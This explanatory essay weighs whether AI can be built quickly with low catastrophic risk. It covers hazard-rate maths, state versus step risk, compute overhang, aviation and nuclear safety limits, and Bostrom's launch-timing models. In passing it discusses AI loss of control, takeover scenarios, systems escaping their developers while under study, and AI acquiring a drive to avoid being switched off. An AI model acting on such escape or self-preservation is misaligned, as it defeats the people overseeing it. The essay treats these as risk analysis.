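# Can a transformative technology be developed quickly while keeping catastrophic risk low?

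## The claim and what it assumes

A transformative technology is one that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some researchers and company heads believe people can build one within years rather than generations, without a serious risk of catastrophe. The claim applies to nuclear reactors and gene splicing as much as to software, but in 2026 the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

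Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called for slower progress that September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). But two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he still believed people can build AI safely.

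### What the words mean

"Catastrophic" covers very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), counts only irreversible harm. The choice of definition affects what a risk estimate means. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a very large harm, but people might well recover from it, so an estimate of its probability is of little use for judging the probability of extinction.

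"Quickly" means within years. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years ago, and now they write most of the software at the leading AI companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current pace, or accelerates dramatically. A project deliberately delayed by a year or two still counts as quick, so someone who wants AI companies to slow down by that much can assert the claim. Someone who thinks only several decades of delay would be enough denies it.

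Some people see little danger in AI, while others see almost no safe way forward. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can manage them by building gradually and inventing countermeasures as they go, in an interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). President Trump also considers the concerns exaggerated, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei is somewhere in the middle. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down for now. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back quite a lot as it approached transformative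 systems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio stresses that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intend, and he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than take the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, compares permanent control of such an AI to a perpetual motion machine. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, want a global pause and then want humans with enhanced minds to work out how to proceed.

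Optimists and pessimists about AI risk mostly share values. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, and only 11 percent were about what is desirable. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the language models may have sorted some disagreements incorrectly. Still, if the result is roughly right, evidence could settle much of the dispute.

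People in the same debates also often argue that AI's benefits are so large that delay would sacrifice too much. That could be true even if the risk were high, so it doesn't support the claim that the risk is low.

### Terms from AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies train and run these systems on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them. The compute developers use for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company has to divide its compute among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research, which is work to make the models less likely to cause harm.

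Much of safety research is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The rest includes testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes the industry's leaders acknowledging that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, with each better model speeding up work on the next. Takeoff is the period in which this process might take AI from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly all mental work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a worked example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years, though the group says it is highly uncertain about that figure.

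### How risk adds up over time

A statement such as "1 percent a month" gives a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To find the risk over a longer period, add up the monthly hazards. The sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

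The answer is slightly less than 12 percent because of the condition "given that it has not happened yet". An irreversible catastrophe in March rules out another in April, so April's 1 percent applies only if the world survives March. With a 99 percent chance of surviving each month, the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89, which leaves a risk of about 11 percent. The exponential is the continuous-time version of this multiplication.

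The correction is tiny over a single year but grows over longer periods. At the same 1 percent a month, after five years H is 0.6 and the probability is 45 percent, and after ten years H is 1.2 and the probability is 70 percent.

Solving the formula for H gives H = −ln(1 − P), where P is the probability and ln the natural logarithm. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, so H is about 1.39. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is nearly 8 percent a month, though the project expects the early months to be safer than the late ones.

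The probability of catastrophe depends only on the total hazard over the period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year and a hazard of 12 percent for a single month both total 0.12, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. How speed affects risk therefore depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a given condition, and how much is step risk, which comes with each advance however long the advance takes.

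### Two ways the claim could be true

The technology might never have been very dangerous, or it might be dangerous and people might manage the danger. In an essay of 2025 on paths to AI safety, Carlsmith draws a distinction that helps to keep these apart. The "problem profile" is how hard the safety problem is as a matter of fact, and nobody can change it. The "competence profile" is how well civilisation responds, and people can change that. The chance of avoiding catastrophe combines the two, summed over every version of the problem that might turn out to be the real one:

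P(no catastrophe) = Σ P(problem) × P(coping, given that problem)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance the problem is easy and a 40 percent chance it is hard. Suppose also that developers cope with an easy problem 99 percent of the time and a hard one half the time. The total chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.594 + 0.2, or about 79 percent. Nearly all of the remaining 21 percent comes from the hard case, so making the easy case safer would barely change the total. Reducing the risk substantially would require either much stronger evidence that the problem is easy or a much higher success rate on hard problems.

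### The first route: little danger to begin with

There are several quite different arguments that AI is not very dangerous. On the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied, ten speakers argued that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. But if the dangerous technology is far off, the transformative one may be too, in which case it can't be developed quickly. The argument supports the claim only if AI well short of superintelligence can transform society. It is also a forecast, and the episodes go back to 2018, before most of the progress that now worries Amodei.

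Other speakers argued that AI need not have a drive to survive and dominate, because evolution gave animals that drive, whereas engineers design AI. Bengio answers that engineers design how a modern AI system learns but do not directly design its behaviour, and that what it learns is complex and opaque. A tendency to keep itself running could also arise as a side effect of a harmless goal, because a system cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

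A more economic version of the claim is that companies will build well-behaved AI because nobody wants to buy AI that behaves badly. Bengio points to fossil fuels and to thalidomide, a drug with horrible side effects, as cases where firms found it profitable to ignore harm to other people. He also argues that with stakes this high, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and he finds that most arguments for that view fall far short.

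Bengio's replies show that nobody has demonstrated that advanced AI is safe by default, but they don't establish that the danger is large. The first route remains a real possibility, though on the present arguments it is a poor basis for planning.

### The second route: danger that people can manage

In Carlsmith's account of the second route, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer needs to keep its frontier inside that range, and Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether it succeeds. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, which widens the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk of a given development, which is needed to find where the range ends. Capability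 restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. He compares the task to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by, and the discipline to stand still until the way is clear.

On this route, the claim holds only if four conditions are met well enough: early failures are small enough to learn from, people can measure the danger in time, safety research produces enough results before the deadline, and developers hold back when they should, despite pressure from rivals.

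The condition about early failures has no counterpart among Carlsmith's three factors. It belongs mostly to the problem profile, since it depends on whether the technology tends to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones. Where it does, each accident gives researchers a problem to work on and assessors something to measure. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether this pattern will hold. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second chance, so recovering from smaller failures proves nothing about it.

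Measuring the danger is what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation, but it must be done in limited time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that make rules too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The AI Futures Project adds that assessing the danger after a failure is useless when a single failure is irreversible. Assessors must therefore judge how dangerous a system is before it causes harm, and often before it exists.

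Safety research corresponds to Carlsmith's safety progress, and it too has a deadline. One can measure its progress by how many times it halves the hazard rate. If a planned system is eight times too dangerous, researchers must halve the hazard rate three times, which takes a year at four months per halving. In Gan's model, a rival sets the deadline, because the leading developer can delay only for as long as the rival would need to catch up. He notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so the number of months needed and the chance of finishing in time are unknown.

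The last condition, Carlsmith's capability restraint, concerns many developers at once. One cautious company does not make the world safe if a less cautious one builds the same system a few months later, and the companies' fear of each other gives both a reason to take more risk. Bengio calls this the coordination problem. He observes that if people solved it perfectly, they would not strictly need to solve alignment, because everyone could refrain from building anything that might escape control.

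Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another, but only up to a point. A world that refrained from developing the technology for fifty years would show restraint and avoid the danger, but the claim would still be false because the technology would not have arrived quickly. The conditions also depend on one another. A convincing measurement of danger makes it easier to persuade a company to stop, and a small, public accident can do the same. Multiplying separate estimates for the four conditions, as if they were independent, will therefore give the wrong answer.

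## How speed raises and lowers risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time humanity is exposed to them, from step risks, which come with a particular change. An asteroid strike is a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that a given asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because humanity is exposed for one more year. Building the first superintelligent AI is closer to a step risk.

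AI development carries both state hazard and step hazard. Gan counts running existing models as state hazard, since the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, brings step hazard, which he counts per unit of capability gained. A pause in development removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Risks from outside AI, such as nuclear war, add to the state hazard.

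### Why delay alone does not help

Let h be the state hazard per month, T the number of months that development takes, and K the total step hazard of all the advances along the way. The cumulative hazard is

H = hT + K

Slowing down increases T but does not change K, so H rises. Delay reduces the risk only if people use the extra months to lower h or K.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the state hazard is 0.2 percent a month and the total step hazard is 0.10.

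| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 60 months, no new protection | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 60 months, safety work halves both hazards | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% |

The last row optimistically assumes that the protection is there from the start. If researchers halve both hazards only at month 30, and all the risky advances come after that, the state hazard is 0.06 for the first half and 0.03 for the second. Adding 0.05 for the steps gives 0.14, the same as the fast path, so the forty-month delay would not have lowered the total risk. If the research lowers only the step hazard, it must cut that hazard by 80 percent to match the fast path.

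Extra time can also help people learn what the harms are. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Koh and Sanguanmoo, models both benefits of extra time and assumes that harms are harder to mitigate once a technology operates at large scale. On that assumption, an extra month is more valuable early than late.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its estimates of state risks outside AI from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts all natural risks to humanity's survival at about 1 in 10,000 per century and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. A year's delay therefore adds about 0.0001 percent from nature and 0.001 percent from nuclear war. The paper's very rough guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. The yearly reduction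 would have to be several hundred times smaller for these state risks to make delay a mistake. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI, and so did not welcome fast progress in computer hardware.

Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe, and a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent it. The 2022 paper treats this as the strongest argument for hurrying. Its figures leave out the danger from AI models already in use, for which nobody has a comparable estimate. If that danger is large, it matters a great deal whether a pause begins before or after such models are in use.

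### When to stop waiting

Even when delay makes a technology safer, waiting longer eventually adds more risk than it removes. Let p be the chance that launching the technology goes well, and let the background hazard be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Another year of research raises p, but it also lowers the chance of surviving until the launch. The rule, which Gan traces to Binder (2021), is to wait as long as the proportional yearly gain in p is larger than the background hazard, and to launch when the two are equal. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence uses the same rule.

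Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and each year of research removes a tenth of the technology's remaining risk. When that risk is 20 percent, another year of research cuts it by two percentage points, so p, the chance of a safe launch, rises from 80 to 82 percent. This proportional gain of 2.5 percent is far larger than the background hazard, so waiting is clearly right. When the risk is 1 percent, another year cuts it by only a tenth of a point, which roughly matches the background hazard. The time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

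Getting from 20 percent to 1 percent at that rate takes nearly thirty years. If research halved the risk every four months, the same reduction would take about a year and a half. Under this rule, whether a dangerous technology can be developed both quickly and safely depends mostly on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

The rule also explains why a frightened government might launch the technology too early. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a risk of about 9 percent from the technology. Publishing a safety technique could then do harm. If the technique cuts the risk from 15 percent to 5 percent, the government launches, although humanity as a whole would have done better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

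### Growing out of danger

Under Binder's rule, development does not change the background hazard until the launch. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let the hazard depend on the level of technology. Knowing how to make nuclear weapons or viruses raises it, and knowing how to make vaccines lowers it. Each level's contribution to the cumulative hazard is its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there, so passing through a level twice as fast halves its contribution.

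For example, if a dangerous stretch of technological development carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, a society that takes fifty years to cross it faces a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, and one that takes twenty-five years faces a 22 percent chance. A society that stops halfway and stays there will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Faster growth might raise the risk over the next few years, because the dangerous inventions come sooner, but still lower the total risk.

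Moving faster through a dangerous period improves long-run survival only if the period ends. If the hazard never falls far enough, the cumulative hazard is infinite and speed makes no difference to long-run survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the period to end because richer people gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In the abstract of their paper's December 2025 version, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is above zero and "may easily be high".

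The conclusion can fail if safety policy follows a schedule that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. In one example, policy divides the hazard by the square of elapsed time. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology grows with time to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls each year, but too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite, so the chance of survival is zero.

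It can also fail if haste makes each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the step hazard per unit of time grow with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The time an advance takes is proportional to one divided by the speed, so its total step hazard is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, as the table above assumes, speed does not affect the step hazard. If ζ is 2, going three times as fast triples it. With the 60-month path's step hazard still at 0.10, the 20-month path has a step hazard of 0.30 and a total hazard of 0.34, which gives a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 20 percent on the slow path. A value above 1 is plausible wherever experiments are riskier in parallel than in sequence, for instance because the result of one would have warned researchers about the next.

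Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that faster growth may reduce risk even then, if the prospect of a richer future leads people to spend more on safety now. They also note, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that any state risk keeps the safest growth rate above zero. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, which few people who want to slow AI propose. The case for speed relies on good regulation, and it is stronger for technology as a whole, where vaccines advance along with viruses, than for pushing one technology ahead of the rest. In Gan's account, the danger from AI rises with capability unless safety knowledge offsets it, so a company that hurries reaches more dangerous models sooner, with no guarantee that there is a safe level of capability beyond them.

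### Starting early to avoid a jump

In February 2023, Sam Altman made a different argument for speed in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is generally smarter than humans. It could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest of the four combinations. A slow takeoff leaves time to work on safety by experiment. He thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less "compute overhang", meaning existing chips not yet used for the most capable AI.

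Suppose the first AGI needs nearly every chip its developer can get. To use a hundred times as much compute, the developer has to wait for more chips, which takes more than three years if the supply doubles every six months. Now suppose instead that AI researchers stop for a decade while chip makers carry on. The first AGI might then need only one percent of the available chips, and its developer could scale it up a hundredfold almost at once.

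*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the fullest version of the case, though its two writers do not entirely believe it. They concede that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. They also argue that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they can see. By contrast, *Technology Speed Limits* assumes that harms get harder to mitigate as a technology grows. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

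One reader of the post guessed that a pause gains about six months now and loses about three later. If so, hurrying is better only if a late month is worth more than two early ones. Another reader thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as an early one. A third objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. An objection to the idea of overhang, raised in the discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, is that if AGI comes very soon, developers will not yet have pushed compute to its limits, so there could be a large overhang anyway.

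The growth in computing since 2023 weakens Altman's argument. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, written the next day, pointed out that even one percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Someone worried about a glut of chips would have little reason to seek such an expansion. Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang. This is partly right, but companies can move chips from serving customers to research, and better algorithms let installed chips do more. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds each year.

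The takeoff is hardly the slow one that Altman hoped an early start would bring. Amodei attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build AI, a cause that an early start does not remove. The fast takeoff doesn't refute Altman, because a later start might have led to an even faster one. He also expected an early start to make coordination easier. In 2023 there were few leading developers, all Western, but the AI Futures Project now estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

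The overhang argument still applies to a badly designed pause. If compute keeps doubling every six months, it quadruples during a one-year pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A company that immediately resumed using its usual share of compute for research would therefore advance about twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. A regulator could prevent this speedup by limiting that share after the pause. Altman wrote in his essay that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, which is close to what he endorsed in September 2026.

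### Invention and adoption

So far "speed" has meant the speed of invention, but an invention changes society only when people use it, which can take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal". They hold that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace of progress in AI methods does not directly determine how quickly AI affects society.

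"AI as Normal Technology" mostly presents evidence of caution in high-stakes work. It cites a review of about fifty uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as criminal sentencing and insurance, which found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The paper also cites a study which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

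If people adopt new AI systems slowly, however quickly developers build them, society's exposure to each system grows slowly and people have time to notice problems. But slow adoption also delays the transformation, which could take decades even if the technology was invented quickly.

The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The group also doubts that hours of use measure importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

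Its more serious point is about who has to adopt AI for it to be dangerous. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, then by governments and armed forces. An AI company is lightly regulated, is very good at using AI, and can immediately put a new model to work on building the next one. If a system escapes its developer's control at that stage, it doesn't matter that hospitals would have taken ten years to buy it. Slow adoption protects people from the harms of widespread use, such as faulty medical software, but protects them much less from a loss of control that starts inside a company.

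Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, partly agree with these critics. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests for recursive self-improvement. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where software can check the answer and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If AI remains weak at open-ended research, people will still have to do part of the work inside AI companies, which would slow the process that most worries the AI Futures Project. The tests cover only current agents, though, and the researchers plan to repeat them as models improve.

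They still think human and organisational change will limit the speed of transformation, but they don't want to preserve every obstacle. For instance, they ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. Clinical trials are slow partly because they protect patients, so a faster method would need to be about as good at catching dangerous drugs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if invention speeds up tenfold but people don't speed up with it. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once AI's contribution is comparable to humanity's, total research effort should therefore rise sharply. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed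 up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate faster technological progress by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In their version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

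Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US drug regulator must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and its meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can increase the total risk when technology accelerates but policy keeps to a fixed schedule. AI advisers could speed up some decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that the accelerated decade would be worse than a century at the normal pace, but they recommend starting now on the slowest work, such as reforming institutions and agreeing how to share power, because some of it will be possible only before the acceleration begins.

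## How low the risk would have to be

A risk is low if the chance of harm is small, and acceptable if the benefits justify it, so an acceptable risk can be high. For example, a patient may sensibly agree to an operation with a 20 percent chance of death if the disease would otherwise kill them within months. Aviation and nuclear regulators have defined low risk numerically, while Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have tried to work out how much risk from AI would be acceptable.

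### Limits for aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer should show that each such failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. The probability must be about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

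The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and divided the total equally among them. This gave each type of failure a limit of one per billion flight hours, a hundred times stricter than the limit for all of them together.

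The FAA tells manufacturers that a calculated failure probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the figure for decades because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service. Nobody has a comparable safety record for AI systems more capable than humans.

US regulators measure reactor risk per year of operation. In 1976 a committee advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed limiting the chance of an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet to one in a million per reactor-year, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1980 the committee proposed a goal of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. A hundred reactors that just met this goal would average about one such meltdown per century.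 The NRC has used the same figure as a goal for damage to the reactor core, though it treats its safety goals as general guidance, not as a test for individual licences. Melted fuel doesn't necessarily escape, and the NRC (1998) describes a stricter guideline for a large release of radioactive material of one in a million per reactor-year, which was proposed for further study.

Two of the committee's reasons for its numbers also matter for AI. First, it doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below one in 10,000, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures, so it proposed a separate limit on the chance that a meltdown would lead to a large release. Second, it compared nuclear power with coal, which would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people through pollution for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. For a nuclear plant producing the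 same amount of electricity, the committee set a limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two, though even these limits were partly a judgement about what was acceptable.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that a government could require each frontier AI company to cause less than 1 percent existential risk per month. That limit is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, more than a hundred times the rate British regulators allowed for all of Concorde's system failures combined, and an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the loss of an aircraft. Toby Ord's estimate for all natural risks to humanity's survival works out to one in a million per year. A company at the limit would create a year's worth of that natural risk in less than five minutes.

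The cap applies to each company separately, so the hazards add up. Three companies at the limit produce a total hazard of 3 percent a month. After 17 months the cumulative hazard is 0.51, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−0.51) ≈ 40 percent

Even if all three companies obeyed the rule every month, the chance of catastrophe over the 17 months could still be 40 percent. Keeping it to 1 percent would require a cap of about 0.02 percent per company per month, fifty times stricter.

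The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its threshold is "enormously high". It considered what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, guessed that regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and derived the monthly figure from that. The cap is therefore a guess at what is achievable under competition, and the project would relax it if China sped up. The group also thinks companies may find even 1 percent extremely difficult to meet, because a training run can produce a more capable system than they expected.

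To enforce such a cap, someone would have to estimate each company's risk as a number. The group notes that a recent risk report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier AI, contains no numerical estimates. Without them, a regulator can't tell whether a company's risk is 1 percent a month, a tenth of that or ten times as much.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Limits like these rest on the assumption that the world without the technology is safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that it is not, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

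His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a well-aligned superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now lengthens the average remaining life if

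(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

The model compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the death rate before launch, m₀, is 2.5 percent a year, and the death rate after a successful launch, m₁, is 0.07 percent. Safety research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch at a continuous rate r. The average person does best if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

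(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

His formula gives the following waits.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

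An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by 1 percent of its current level. Waiting a year raises the chance of success only from 50 to 50.5 percent, while 2.5 percent of the population dies in the meantime. If research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year, the wait is short because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still reduces the risk enough to justify the delay.

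If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's answer is to wait eight months and launch when the risk is 19 percent. The earlier example of when to stop waiting used the same figures and gave a wait of nearly thirty years. In that example, the only harm from waiting was the destruction of humanity, whereas Bostrom also counts every death from illness and old age. Most of the disagreement about his paper is over which of these harms to count.

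Bostrom refines the calculation in several ways. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life lose most of their value. Aversion to risk also lengthens the wait. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait. These changes usually don't lead to very long delays.

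### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Those models let developers launch AGI at any time and assume that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom's more elaborate version separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, fast for about a year after that, and then slower. The best pause therefore starts once the system exists and usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios it is also worth hurrying towards AGI to reach this period sooner, so he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

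The model assumes the burst of safety progress, which is reasonable, and also assumes that the catastrophe would happen at launch. If a system could escape its developer's control while researchers were still studying it, hurrying to build it would bring the danger sooner, and the pause would begin too late. Bostrom considers that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous before launch, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. In his model, this shortens the best pause because waiting becomes riskier.

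He also drops the assumption that developers know how dangerous their system is. In this version, the risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and developers run a series of tests. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Developers do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine tests in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight in ten, so a handful of tests can hardly tell them apart. The tests are also useful only if whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

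Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, pushing development into military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead on safety work, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### What economic growth is worth

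The main benefit in Bostrom's paper is longer life, whereas Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with economic growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for every year people use it. He made up the 1 percent for illustration.

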